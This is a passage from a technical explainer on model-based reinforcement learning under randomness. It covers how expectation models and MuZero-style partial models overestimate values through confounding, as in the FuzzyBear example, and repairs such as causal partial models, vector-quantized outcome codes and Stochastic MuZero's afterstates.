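The expectation model also fails near a cliff. Suppose each gust pushes the robot 3 units to the left or right with equal probability, and its reward is minus the squared distance from the line. The cliff edge is 2 units to the left of the line, and going over it reduces the reward by another 100. The expectation model predicts a reward of 0 for standing on the line, but half of the gusts push the robot over the edge, so its average reward is −59. If it stood 1.5 units to the right instead, it would never fall and would average −11.25. The dynamics are still linear, but the penalty for falling means the reward is no longer quadratic.

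### Values that are linear in the features

As noted earlier, an average is also enough when the value function is linear in the features, so that V(s) = w · s. The proof starts from the full distribution of next states, with which a planning update moves the value of s towards

maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) w · s′ ]

The weights are the same for every next state, so they can move outside the sum:

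maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ w · Σ p(s′ | s, a) s′ ]

The remaining sum is the average next state, so an expectation model gives the same update, as Kudashkina and colleagues proved.

On the three-lane road, the right features would have prevented the crash. If the state contains only the obstacle's position, no linear function of that position can represent a crash in the middle lane and safety in the lanes on either side. If the state contains a separate indicator for each lane, the average next state is 0.5 for the left lane, 0 for the middle and 0.5 for the right. Multiplying each by −100 gives the correct values of −50, 0 and −50.

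Only the value function has to be linear, and the model that predicts the average may be any function of the state. A linear model can be badly wrong. Wan and colleagues constructed a problem with two states and one feature, in which the agent evaluates a policy other than the one that collected the data. The best linear model led to a weight of 0.953, while the real data led to 8.89.

The average must also include transitions that end the episode. Kudashkina and colleagues represent the state after an ending as a list of zeros, so it adds nothing to the value. Suppose an action ends the episode 40 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to a state with a value of 10. The action's future value is 6 before discounting. If the builder trains the model only on transitions where the episode continued, the planner uses 10 because the model leaves out the chance of the episode ending.

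The proof doesn't cover updates to the values of actions, which need the average of a maximum over next actions. An expectation model gives the maximum of the averages instead. Kudashkina and colleagues give an example in which an initial action leads to one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, action A earns 0 and action B earns −5, and in the second the rewards are swapped. An agent that can tell which state it is in can always earn 0. If each state has its own indicator, the model predicts 0.5 for both, so A and B each appear to earn −2.5. A planner would then reject the initial action in favor of a certain reward of −1.

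They saw the same failure in a corridor of nine cells, where each move went the wrong way a third of the time. An agent that used an expectation model to update action values never reached the best behaviour, while one that learned them directly from experience did as well as planning with the true model. In another version, moves failed one time in ten and the goal switched ends every 500 episodes. There, an agent that used an expectation model to update state values performed well and recovered fastest after each switch.

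The problem returns with longer predictions, because the planner has to feed the average next state back into the model. If the model isn't linear, its prediction for the average state generally differs from the average of its predictions for the possible next states. Even with a linear model, the planner can't choose a different second action for each possible next state. Kudashkina and colleagues therefore advise against multi-step predictions with expectation models. Many deep-learning agents make such predictions and use a neural network for the value function, so the proof doesn't cover them unless the value is linear in the features the model predicts.

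### Benchmarks that reward memory

A high benchmark score is little evidence that an agent can handle chance if the benchmark contains hardly any. In the default Atari environment, the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same game. Standard simulated walking and running tasks are similar. A physics engine computes each movement from the previous position and the forces applied, and usually only the starting position is random.

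An agent called the Brute demonstrated the weakness in Atari games. It replayed and extended sequences of actions that had scored well, without using the screen. In 2018 Machado and colleagues recommended sticky actions as a remedy. At each step there is a fixed chance, typically 25 per cent, that the game repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the one it chose. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action then has a 0.3 per cent chance of running exactly as planned.

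To check that MuZero wasn't exploiting the determinism of Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared its performance in Ms. Pacman with and without sticky actions at 25 per cent, using five training runs for each. Their supplement shows the results as learning curves and gives no final scores for the sticky version.

Even if the curves were identical, we would learn little about how MuZero responds to serious risks. Sticky actions delay a change of direction by a third of a step on average, and by four steps or more only once in 256 changes. The agent sees the result on the next screen and can usually correct it, so the delay does lasting harm mainly when a ghost is very close. In the same supplement, Schrittwieser and colleagues also report that longer searches improved MuZero's play much more in Go than in Ms. Pacman, so errors in the search may have had less effect on its Ms. Pacman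 score.

Random starting positions are an even weaker test. MuZero averaged 243,401 points in Ms. Pacman when each game began with a random idle period, and 230,650 when it began from a position taken from human play. In both cases, the rest of the game was deterministic.

Benchmarks with explicit probabilities can hide the problem too. Yoon and colleagues ran the version of FF-Replan that could choose its outcomes on the 2006 competition problems, as an unofficial entry. It did best in five of the nine types of task and never came lower than second. With exploding blocks, it succeeded in 52 per cent of trials, compared with 43 per cent for the official winner. It had succeeded in only 5 of 30 trials on the 2004 version, but they found that the 2006 problems gave a planner much less reason to avoid explosions. Many of the 2006 driving problems needed no careful choice of route, and in others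 FF-Replan was lucky not to get a flat tyre.

They proposed that future organisers use a replanner to help design problems on which replanning does badly. A builder can screen a simulated task in the same way, by giving a deterministic replanner the true rules and comparing its average return with that of a planner that uses the probabilities. If the returns are about equal, a learned agent's high score on that task is no evidence that it can plan under risk. The returns are most likely to differ when the agent has to commit before it knows the outcome, can't easily recover from bad luck, and could have chosen a safer action with a higher average return.

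## Finding the error in a MuZero-style search

MuZero's dynamics network returns a single latent state for each action, but that state doesn't have to describe a real or averaged situation. If an action can lead to either of two situations, the latent state can encode both with their probabilities, and the prediction network can return the correct average value. MuZero can therefore avoid the mistake made by the expectation model that placed an obstacle in an empty lane.

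The error comes from the actions in the training data. Schrittwieser and colleagues define the value after k steps as the average return given the past observations and the next k recorded actions. The recorded agent saw the result of each action before choosing the next, so its later actions contain information about its earlier luck. In the driving task, a careful driver brakes as soon as the car ahead does. Recordings of "stay close, then keep accelerating" therefore come mostly from runs in which the car ahead kept going, and a model given only the actions will predict a high return for that sequence.

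### Two bears in a forest

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) isolates this error in a small task called FuzzyBear. An agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. It sees which bear it has met, then either hugs it or runs away. The reward for hugging is 1 for a teddy and −0.5 for a grizzly, and the reward for running is always 0. In a second version, AvoidFuzzyBear, the agent can also stay at home for a guaranteed reward of 0.6. The best policy in the forest is to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, which gives an average reward of 0.5, so the agent should stay at home.

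Suppose a model learns from recordings in which the agent made the right choice 90 per cent of the time with either bear. The model receives the starting state s₀, the first action a₀ and the second action a₁, but not the bear s₁. It learns this probability for each reward r:

p(r | s₀, a₀, a₁) = Σ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) p(r | s₁, a₁)

The sum runs over the two bears. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each bear among the recordings that contain these two actions:

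p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, a₁) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁) / Σ p(s₁′ | s₀, a₀) π(a₁ | s₁′)

The error arises because the formula includes π, the behaviour policy. For "visit, then hug", the probability of a teddy is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The model therefore predicts a reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

This prediction describes the recordings correctly, but deciding in advance to hug doesn't make a teddy more likely. A planner needs the probability of each reward when it sets both actions itself, without regard to the bear. Causal inference writes this with a "do" in front of each action:

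p(r | s₀, do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) p(r | s₁, a₁)

The behaviour policy no longer appears, and each bear keeps its probability of 0.5, so the average reward for "visit, then hug" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

In AvoidFuzzyBear, a planner that uses the first formula compares 0.85 with 0.6 and visits the forest. Once there, the agent sees the bear and can plan again, so it may still earn 0.5 on average. That is 0.1 less than it would have earned at home and 0.35 less than the planner predicted.

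The model's average prediction is correct as long as the agent keeps behaving as before. The model predicts 0.85 for hugging and 0 for running, and the recordings contain equal numbers of each, so the average is 0.425. The agent earned the same average in the forest, where it averaged 0.9 with a teddy and −0.05 with a grizzly. The overestimate appears when the search takes the higher of the two predictions, because choosing "hug" inside the model also makes a teddy more likely.

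Rezende and colleagues call a model partial if it neither receives nor predicts everything the agent observes. MuZero's model is partial because it receives only actions, and no observations, after the first latent state. Anything that influenced the recorded actions but is missing from the model's input can act as a confounder. In their medical example, a model could learn from records that leaving hospital makes patients healthier, when patients actually leave because they have recovered.

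This kind of confounding needs an outcome that the model can't predict, a behaviour policy that reacted to the outcome, and a plan that includes the reaction. A deterministic environment removes the first condition if the model starts with all the relevant information. A behaviour policy that doesn't depend on observations removes the second, but it would need an enormous amount of data to reach interesting situations. A search that looks only one action ahead removes the third, because the model has the same information the agent had when it chose that action.

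### Why the error grows as the agent improves

If past behaviour was right with probability q, the model predicts 1.5q − 0.5 for "visit, then hug", which is twice what the past behaviour earned in the forest. The fixed sequence earns 0.25 for any q.

| Right choices in the recordings | Predicted reward for "visit, then hug" | Average reward of past behaviour in the forest | Planner's choice when home pays 0.6 |
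|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | Home |
| 70% | 0.55 | 0.275 | Home |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.35 | Forest |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.425 | Forest |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | Forest |

The planner starts to choose the forest when q, the percentage of the time that past behaviour was right, passes about 73 per cent. When q is below 50 per cent, the model underestimates the sequence's value. At 40 per cent, for example, it predicts 0.10 for a sequence that earns 0.25.

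More experience doesn't correct the overestimate. As the agent gets better at recognising bears, it hugs only teddies, so every recorded episode with "visit, then hug" has a reward of 1. Random exploration weakens the link between the bear and the action, but only gradually. If the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise acts perfectly, the predicted reward is 1 − 0.75ε. More than half of its actions in the forest would have to be random for the prediction to fall below 0.6.

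In the forest, the three terms of the inequality for a single decision are 0.25, 0.5 and 1. A model trained on data from a perfect policy predicts 1, as if the agent could choose the bear as well as the action.

Replacing the model's prediction with the correct value of each fixed sequence makes the planner underestimate the forest instead. The best fixed sequence earns only 0.25 because it can't react to the bear. In AvoidFuzzyBear the planner still correctly stays at home. But if staying at home earned 0.4, this planner would stay there and earn 0.1 less than the 0.5 available in the forest, whereas the confounded model's prediction of 0.85 would lead the agent to the forest. A correct planner has to evaluate policies that react to the bear, so it needs a model that separates the possible outcomes.

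### What happened in experiments

Rezende and colleagues first measured the error without any inaccuracy from training. They generated 500 random policies for FuzzyBear and calculated what a perfectly trained model would predict from each policy's data. The better the policy, the more the confounded model's best predicted value exceeded the most the agent could earn. With bad policies, the model was too pessimistic.

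In the same analysis of AvoidFuzzyBear, planning with the confounded model again gave overoptimistic values and led to the forest. According to the formula, the link between bear and action is strong enough to cause this when the behaviour policy hugs teddies more than 2.75 times as often as grizzlies. The predicted value of hugging then exceeds 0.6.

They then trained neural networks and planned with expectimax, a search that takes the maximum value at the agent's decisions and the average at chance events. On AvoidFuzzyBear, the confounded model led the agent to a worse choice at search depths of three or more than at shallower depths. A depth of three covers a decision, a chance event and another decision, so it is the first to include an action that the recorded agent chose after seeing the bear. Including the chance event in the tree didn't help, because the model didn't use the event's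 outcome.

An agent can make the same mistake without a search tree. In a Dyna-style test, the recorded agent visited the forest half the time and made the right choice there with probability 0.9. Rezende and colleagues trained a new policy entirely on episodes generated by the model, then ran it in the real task 50 times. The policy trained on the confounded model earned less than 0.6, although the model had predicted more than 0.6. A model that included the missing information about the recorded agent's choices produced the best policy and predicted its reward correctly.

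The error also appeared in MiniPacman, a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts. Each game began with two ghosts, and more appeared as the agent completed levels. Every model learned from games played by the same fixed, pretrained policy, so exploration did not differ between them. The agent scored visibly lower with the confounded model than with the corrected one, using either expectimax or Monte Carlo tree search. Neither model could learn from the results of its own search, as MuZero normally does, which made the test harder than ordinary training, but equally so for both models.

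Even a model that predicts images can be confounded if it doesn't feed the images back into its next prediction. In a 3D maze, food appeared at random on the left or the right, and a trained agent turned towards it. A model that received only the agent's turns predicted food too often, because in the recordings of that agent a turn usually led to food.

### Why MuZero did better than expected

Rezende and colleagues found that a MuZero-style search still did surprisingly well in stochastic environments, even with the confounded model. They examined its search trees on AvoidFuzzyBear and identified four reasons.

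First, the model predicts the value of the first action correctly. With the 90 per cent data, visiting the forest has a predicted value of 0.425, below the 0.6 for staying at home, so the search is less likely to explore the forest.

The second is that the policy network guides which actions the search tries. After "visit", the network gives hugging about the same probability as it had in the recordings. A skilled agent hugs every teddy and runs from every grizzly, so if most bears are grizzlies, the network gives running the higher probability and the search spends less time on hugging, the overvalued action. Rezende and colleagues ran their tree search experiment with a 55 per cent chance of a teddy, which makes hugging the more common action. The best forest policy then earns 0.55, which is still less than staying at home earns.

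The third reason is that the search averages the values it finds along each branch. This average includes the correct value of the first action, whose weight becomes small only after many simulations. But averaging can stop preventing the error after very few simulations. Suppose the first simulation in the forest branch returns 0.425 and every later one chooses hugging and returns 0.85. After two simulations the average is 0.64, already more than the value of staying at home, and after 50 it is 0.84.

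The fourth applies only to searches with chance nodes. Chance nodes add branches to the tree, so the same number of simulations searches it less deeply, and the result depends more on the value of the first action being correct.

None of this changes the prediction of 0.85 for "visit, then hug". The search uses the prediction less than a full search would, so more simulations could bring the error back. A high score is also weak evidence that the values deep in the tree are right, because Schrittwieser and colleagues found that a fully trained MuZero still played Atari well with a single simulation per move, when the policy network alone chose its moves.

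### What value equivalence guarantees

MuZero's model makes no attempt to reproduce the world in full, so we need another standard for calling it correct. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one based on the Bellman update for a policy π:

T_π v(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The update takes any function v that assigns a number to each state and returns the average reward for one step plus the discounted average of v at the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if the update gives the same result under both models for every policy and function in those sets.

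Suppose a planner uses only one function, in which meeting a teddy is worth 1 and meeting a grizzly is worth 0. A model in which the forest always leads to a single state worth 0.5 is then value equivalent to the real forest, although it contains neither bear. Each additional policy or function adds a constraint, so fewer models remain equivalent. With finitely many states and actions, one policy for each action and as many independent functions as states are enough to determine the true transition probabilities.

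The guarantee therefore depends on which policies the training covers. Grimm and colleagues describe MuZero's training as value equivalence for open-loop action sequences drawn from its own policy, but acknowledge that this omits many details. Rezende and colleagues' example shows that one of these details matters when outcomes are random. The correct value of the open-loop sequence "visit, then hug" is 0.25, but the average in the recordings is 0.85. The two would agree only if the recorded agent had chosen its second action without regard to the bear.

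In a follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) replaced the single update with a policy's full value function. They proved that if a model gives the correct value function for every deterministic policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. Such a model can still be wrong about how the environment works. In a stochastic maze of four rooms, one of their models predicted many diagonal moves that the real maze doesn't allow, yet it gave every policy the correct value.

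MuZero's training doesn't provide this guarantee. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of its loss, the number that training minimises. They showed that, under a smoothness assumption, a small loss limits the model's value error only for the policy that collects the data. The bear model is accurate for that policy, since it correctly predicts 0.425 for going to the forest and acting as before. A planner searches for a different policy, and the limit doesn't apply to the model's error there.

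To cover more policies, they stored MuZero's earlier policies with their value functions and trained the model to predict those values too. Over 57 Atari games and 500 million frames of play, this improved the median score by a small but significant amount. Atari has too little randomness to test whether the change would help with confounding.

### When the MuZero loss learns the wrong values

Replacing the deterministic dynamics network with a stochastic one can introduce an error if the builder keeps the same loss. Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if minimising it always leads to a correct solution when the network can represent one. They proved that the MuZero loss is calibrated for deterministic models, even in stochastic environments, but not for stochastic models.

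The problem arises because training compares one state drawn from the model with one real outcome, and the two draws are independent. If x̂ is the model's state and x′ the real one, the average squared difference between their values has three parts:

E[(V(x̂) − V(x′))²] = (E[V(x̂)] − E[V(x′)])² + Var(V(x̂)) + Var(V(x′))

The first part measures the error in the model's average value. The middle part penalises the model for producing varied outcomes, even when the real outcomes vary just as much. The last part is the same for every model.

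Suppose an agent entering the forest has a 55 per cent chance of meeting a teddy, worth 1, and otherwise meets a grizzly, worth 0. A stochastic model with the correct probabilities has an average loss of 0.495. A model that always predicts a teddy has a lower loss, 0.45, so training favours it and the predicted value of the forest rises from 0.55 to 1. If grizzlies were slightly more common than teddies, training would favour a model that always predicts a grizzly, and the predicted value would be 0.

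Averaging several draws from the model reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it. With two draws in this example, the loss is lowest for a model that predicts a teddy 60 per cent of the time. Voelcker and colleagues instead estimate the model's variance from two or more draws and subtract it from the loss. On average, this corrects the error exactly, and it needs no extra data because a builder can draw from the model as often as needed.

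A second error affects the value function, even if the stochastic model is perfect. When the model draws a teddy but the agent really met a grizzly, training moves the teddy's value towards the return that followed the grizzly. In the forest example, the training loss is lowest when both bears have a value of 0.55. Subtracting the variance ensures that the average value is right, but not that each state's value is. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning the value function with a standard method that compares each state's value with what followed that same state.

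### When a deterministic latent model is enough

A deterministic latent model avoids both errors if it can predict a state with the right value. In the forest example, a latent state worth 0.55 has an average loss of 0.2475, lower than that of either stochastic model. Voelcker and colleagues prove, for the single-step case, that such a state always exists if the set of states is connected, with no gaps, and the transition probabilities, the encoding into latent states and the value function are all continuous. The value function then takes every value between its lowest and highest. The average value of the possible next states lies in that range, so some single state has exactly that value.

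The proof shows only that a suitable model exists, and training may still fail to find it. The proof also doesn't rule out confounding in longer sequences. In the bear task, the model's value for the first action was already correct, and the error began with the second action.

Many later agents also train the model to predict the encoding of the next observation. This extra loss helps when rewards are rare and the value function is still poor, but it can undo the advantage of a flexible latent state. If the encoding is random and the loss uses squared error, the best single prediction is the average encoding, so the loss pushes the latent model towards an expectation model. It agrees with MuZero's original loss only if the value function is linear in the encoding, apart from a constant. The original MuZero doesn't use this extra loss, but a builder who adds it has to consider the averaging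 error again.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the losses on randomly generated problems with 50 states and ten possible successors per state. They fixed the policy, measured only the error in the predicted values, and varied the amount of randomness across 1,000 problems. When the environment was nearly deterministic, correcting the loss for the model did not help. As randomness increased, the corrected loss gave the lowest errors. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because its error depended on the randomness of the model rather than the environment, and the stochastic models began training with widely spread predictions.

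Voelcker and colleagues also trained agents on seven simulated walking and running tasks with humanoid and dog bodies, using an architecture similar to MuZero's. With stochastic models, correcting the MuZero loss clearly improved performance on the humanoid tasks and made less difference on the dog tasks. The best humanoid results came from deterministic models trained with a loss that compared only the values of predicted and real states, while a separate loss trained the value function. Stochastic models did better on the dog tasks, but the dog simulator is deterministic, so their advantage can't have come from predicting random outcomes. The researchers suggest that stochastic models make it harder for the learned value function to exploit the model's errors.

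## Repairing tree search by separating choices from chance

To plan correctly when outcomes are random, a tree search has to take the maximum over the agent's actions, average over outcomes by their probabilities, and let later actions depend on the outcome. One formula does all three:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(c | s, a) maxₐ′ Q(s_c, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, r(s, a) is the average immediate reward, c is an outcome, and s_c is the situation it leads to. The sum runs over all outcomes. The formula is called a backup because the search uses it to carry values from later situations back to earlier ones.

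The maximum is inside the sum, so the agent can choose a different next action after each outcome. The probability p(c | s, a) depends on the action taken before the outcome but not on the next action, a′. In the forest with two bears, the formula gives a visit its correct value of 0.5, because the agent hugs the teddy for 1 and runs from the grizzly for 0. With the maximum outside the sum, the value drops to 0.25, the most that any fixed sequence of actions can earn on average. In MuZero's confounded model, the probabilities also depend on a′, and the value rises to 0.85 if the recorded agent chose correctly 90 per cent of the time.

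Adding chance nodes to MuZero's tree also requires changing the model, which must predict each outcome's probability before the next action and then take the outcome as an input. The designer must also choose how to represent the outcome, since predicting a complete image at every step is slow and gives the tree far too many branches. This representation can be something the agent already computes when it acts, or a code that the model learns from the next observation.

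### Using the agent's intended action

Rezende and colleagues call their repair a causal partial model. It predicts a small variable z, chosen so that the agent's state, which reflects what it has seen, can affect its action only through z. The simplest choice for z is the action the agent intends to take, before any random exploration. In the forest, the agent sees the bear and intends to hug it or run. With a small probability ε, it takes a random action instead.

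During training, the model learns to predict the intention from its own latent state. It then uses the intention and the executed action to compute the next latent state. During planning, chance nodes branch over intentions and decision nodes branch over actions, so the planner can follow an intention or override it.

This removes the confounding because, once the intention is known, the executed action gives no further information about the bear. The action differs from the intention only because of random exploration. In causal inference, a variable that blocks a hidden cause in this way is called a backdoor. Such variables are often hard to find in recorded data, but here the builder designed the agent and can choose any quantity through which all the information must pass.

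Suppose again that the recorded agent chose correctly with 90 per cent of bears of each kind. It intended to hug in half of its visits and to run in the other half.

- When it intended to hug, the bear was a teddy 90 per cent of the time. Hugging is worth 0.85 on average and running is worth 0.
- When it intended to run, the bear was a teddy 10 per cent of the time. Hugging is worth −0.35 on average and running is worth 0.

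The best choice after each intention is to follow it, so the forest is worth 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.425. Staying at home earns 0.6, so the agent correctly stays home. The 0.85 that misled the confounded planner is still in the tree, but the planner now weights it by its probability of 0.5.

The same calculation for other levels of skill gives the best value that each model predicts for the forest:

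| Right choices in the recordings | Confounded model | Causal partial model | Average reward of past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0.425 | −0.175 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the causal partial model, the predicted value never exceeds 0.5, the most an agent can earn in the forest. The agent can always achieve the predicted value in the real environment by forming its old intention and then doing what the plan prescribes for that intention. In the first row, the old agent was almost always wrong, so the best plan is to do the opposite of what it intended. The confounded model can't represent that plan, and the best one it can represent is to run from every bear.

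The prediction can still be too low, because the planner can react only to what the intention reveals. If staying at home earned 0.45, a planner with the 90 per cent data would stay there, although an agent that looks at the bear and always chooses correctly earns 0.5 in the forest. Rezende and colleagues address this by searching again once the agent has seen the bear, then retraining the model on the improved behaviour. This works only if the agent still visits the forest sometimes.

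A more informative z would let the planner distinguish more situations. Rezende and colleagues also consider three other choices for z: the policy's full list of action probabilities, an internal layer of the policy network, and the agent's entire state. The entire state is the most informative, but it is large, hard to predict and full of irrelevant detail. The intended action has only as many values as there are actions, even when the agent sees complex images.

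### Search results and the need for exploration

When Rezende and colleagues ran expectimax with a depth of three on AvoidFuzzyBear, only the confounded model failed to solve the task. The successful models included one that used the intended action as z and others that grouped observations or action probabilities into a few clusters and used the cluster number as z.

In MiniPacman, Monte Carlo tree search with the causal partial model found a much better policy than the pretrained one that had collected the data. The repair required few new components because MuZero's policy network, which already predicts the agent's action, also supplied the probabilities at the chance nodes.

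They also tested the repair in the 3D maze with randomly placed food. Here, z was the list of action probabilities. For each episode, they showed the model three frames that didn't reveal the food's location, generated five possible continuations and checked the first 25 frames of each for food. Unlike the confounded model, the causal partial model produced food in about half of the continuations, which matches its random placement. When they fed in the z of a trained agent that had seen the food, the model consistently produced food, which shows that z carried the missing information.

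The repair stopped working later in training. As the policy became more deterministic, the causal partial model also began to produce too much food. Rezende and colleagues report that continued random exploration prevents this.

Exploration matters in the forest because, if the agent always does what it intends, the recordings contain no case in which it intended to run but hugged. The model's prediction for that case is then based only on examples of successful hugs. In the tree search experiments, the exploration rate ε was 0.01. With two actions, an agent that intends to run then hugs in 0.5 per cent of cases, so 10,000 visits to the forest yield only about 25 examples if it intends to run on half of them. Turning exploration off to get a better score may bring the overestimate back.

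The method also needs data from an agent whose intentions were recorded. If the recordings include the probability of each intention and the exploration rule, the builder can reconstruct likely intentions afterwards, but records of human drivers or chess players contain only what people did. The builder can instead weight each recorded episode by the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. For a plan that always hugs, a hugged grizzly would count 1/0.1 = 10 times and a hugged teddy about 1.1 times, which restores the correct average of 0.25. This also requires the old policy's probabilities, and the builder must refit the model for each new policy. When the two policies differ a lot, the weights become very large and the estimates noisy.

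### Learning a code for each outcome

Ozair, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, avoid the need for recorded intentions by learning what the outcomes are. They first train two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder receives the states up to and including the next one, and the actions that led there, and outputs a code from a finite list. The decoder receives this code and the same history without the next state, and is trained to reconstruct the next state.

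The decoder already receives the past and the action, so the code only needs to carry what they leave undetermined. In the forest, one code could stand for "teddy" and another for "grizzly". Vector quantisation produces the codes by replacing the encoder's output with the nearest vector in a learned list, called the codebook.

A second network, the transition model, learns from sequences in which actions and codes alternate. After an action, it predicts the probability of each code. After a code, it predicts the next action. It also gives a value at both points. The search tree alternates between actions and codes too.

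With perfect codes for the two bears, the model gives each code a probability of 0.5 after "visit". The planner hugs after one code and runs after the other, so it correctly values the forest at 0.5. This is better than the 0.425 from the intended action, because the code identifies the bear and the old agent's intention was sometimes wrong.

The timing of the information prevents confounding here. The encoder doesn't receive the agent's next action, and the transition model predicts the code before that action. If the code also captures everything relevant in the new state, the next action adds no information about what happened.

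At a chance node, the search picks the code k that maximises

Q̂(s, k) + P(k | s) U(s, k)

where P is the predicted probability and U is a bonus that shrinks as the search visits k more often. The builder sets Q̂ to zero for a neutral environment, to minus the code's value for an opponent, or to plus its value for a partner who wants the agent to succeed. With the last setting, the search favours lucky outcomes. That is reasonable for a cooperative partner, but for dice or traffic it would recreate the original error inside a correct stochastic model.

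In the neutral setting, the search in effect chooses the code with the highest P(k)/(N(k) + 1), where N(k) counts earlier visits. If two codes have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the first four visits include three to the likelier code and one to the other. According to the appendix to *Vector Quantized Models for Planning*, this matches the predicted probabilities more closely than random draws do.

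### Chess with the opponent as part of the environment

To test the method, Ozair and colleagues turned chess into a stochastic game by removing the opponent's moves from the agent's list of actions, so each of the agent's moves appeared to lead to one of several positions. All the agents learned from about 3.5 million recorded human games and never played during training. Each played 200 games, half as White and half as Black, against the chess program Stockfish and against other agents.

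A MuZero that saw only its own moves played considerably worse than one that saw both sides' moves, and more search made it weaker. This would be expected if deeper search relies more on the model's confounded predictions. For example, the plan "move the knight, then capture the queen" appears in recorded games only when the opponent left the queen unprotected or overlooked the threat, so a model that sees only one side's moves associates the plan with winning.

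Ozair and colleagues also trained the MuZero agents for three times as long, to account for the computing time spent pretraining the codes. The version that saw only its own moves did not improve, and with 1,200 simulations per move it won less often against every level of Stockfish they tried.

The agent with learned codes played about as well as the MuZero that saw both sides' moves, and the two had similar win rates against each other. This result used chance nodes that select the opponent's reply that is worst for the agent. With neutral nodes, the agent played less well and gained nothing from more simulations. Ozair and colleagues attribute this to the neutral model predicting the replies of human players with a wide range of ratings, while Stockfish at a high level plays differently. Averaging over human replies is too optimistic against an opponent that rarely makes human mistakes.

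The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that a model needs to represent separate outcomes, but weaker evidence that it should average over them, because a chess opponent doesn't move at random. The right backup formula depends on what determines each outcome. If an adversary does, the formula should use the adversary's best reply instead of the average.

Ozair and colleagues also tested the codes in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D mazes seen from the agent's viewpoint. They gave each model 16 frames, sampled 1,000 continuations and measured how closely the best one matched what happened. A deterministic model did far worse than every model with random outcomes, because it predicted the mean of all possible futures. The learned codes were competitive with the best alternatives. This measure shows whether a model can produce the real outcome, but not whether it does so with the right frequency.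 A planner needs both, and this experiment involved no planning.

### Stochastic MuZero

In *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*, Antonoglou and colleagues (2022) built the same separation into MuZero. Their agent, Stochastic MuZero, splits each step in two. The action first leads to an afterstate, the situation after the agent has acted but before the chance outcome. In backgammon, this is the board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls the dice. The chance outcome then leads from the afterstate to the next state.

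The method adds two networks to MuZero's original three. One computes a latent afterstate from the latent state and the action, and the other predicts the afterstate's value and the probability of each outcome. The dynamics network now takes an afterstate and an outcome instead of a state and an action. During training, an encoder turns the next observation into one of a fixed number of codes, which represents the outcome, and the second new network learns to predict that code. The encoder and the five planning networks are trained together, with no separate stage for learning to reconstruct observations.

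DeepMind's *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022) shows how the search follows the backup rule. At a decision node, the search picks the action with the highest score, as MuZero does. At a chance node, it draws a code at random according to the predicted probabilities, regardless of the codes' values. Each node's value is the average over all simulations that passed through it. When the search later tries "hug", the bear's code is already fixed, so that action can't make a teddy more likely.

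Stochastic MuZero's training also avoids the mismatch between predicted and real outcomes that Voelcker and colleagues found in stochastic models trained with the MuZero loss. During training, the model receives the code of the real outcome, so a prediction made after "teddy" is compared with what followed a teddy.

The clearest comparison with deterministic MuZero comes from 2048, a single-player puzzle. The player slides numbered tiles on a four-by-four grid to merge equal ones, and after each move a new tile appears on a random empty square. HyperAI's page on *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* lists these average scores, which it has evidently rounded:

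| Agent | Average score in 2048 |
|---|---|
| MuZero | 300,000 |
| Stochastic MuZero | 500,000 |
| AlphaZero with a simulator | 500,000 |

*On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) reports a score of about 510,000 for Stochastic MuZero. That is not much lower than the score of AlphaZero, which had access to the real rules, including how new tiles appear, so learning the outcomes from data reduced the score little, if at all. Using a deterministic model lowered the score by about 200,000 points compared with both, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that loss came from confounding and how much from the inability to plan different responses to different tiles.

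Julian Schrittwieser, a co-author of the work, reports in a 2022 post that Stochastic MuZero beat the backgammon program GNUbg at its Grandmaster setting with a much smaller search. GNUbg looks three moves ahead, with about 20 legal moves and 21 distinct dice rolls at each stage, so it examines several million positions. DeepMind's pseudocode uses 1,600 simulations for backgammon. Stochastic MuZero also significantly outperformed MuZero in the stochastic environments and matched or exceeded methods that had a perfect simulator, according to a summary in the technology outlet Synced (He, 2022).

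Go has no chance events, so it was used to check that the repair does no harm in deterministic games. Stochastic MuZero played as well as standard MuZero, and its model learned to predict a single outcome for each move. In backgammon, the model used 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. Schrittwieser's post doesn't give the probability the model assigned to each outcome. Someone building a model for a similar dice game can check these probabilities directly, since each double should have a probability of 1/36 and every other roll 1/18.

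Researchers have continued to use the design. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) uses a related agent, Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, which has the same alternating nodes and trains more efficiently. A version with a learned model had already played 2048 successfully. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview published in August, still presents Stochastic MuZero as the extension of MuZero for stochastic environments, and describes LightZero, a 2023 toolkit for comparing agents of this family. These works apply or describe the method, so the main evidence that it beats a deterministic model still comes from the team that invented it.

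### What chance nodes cost

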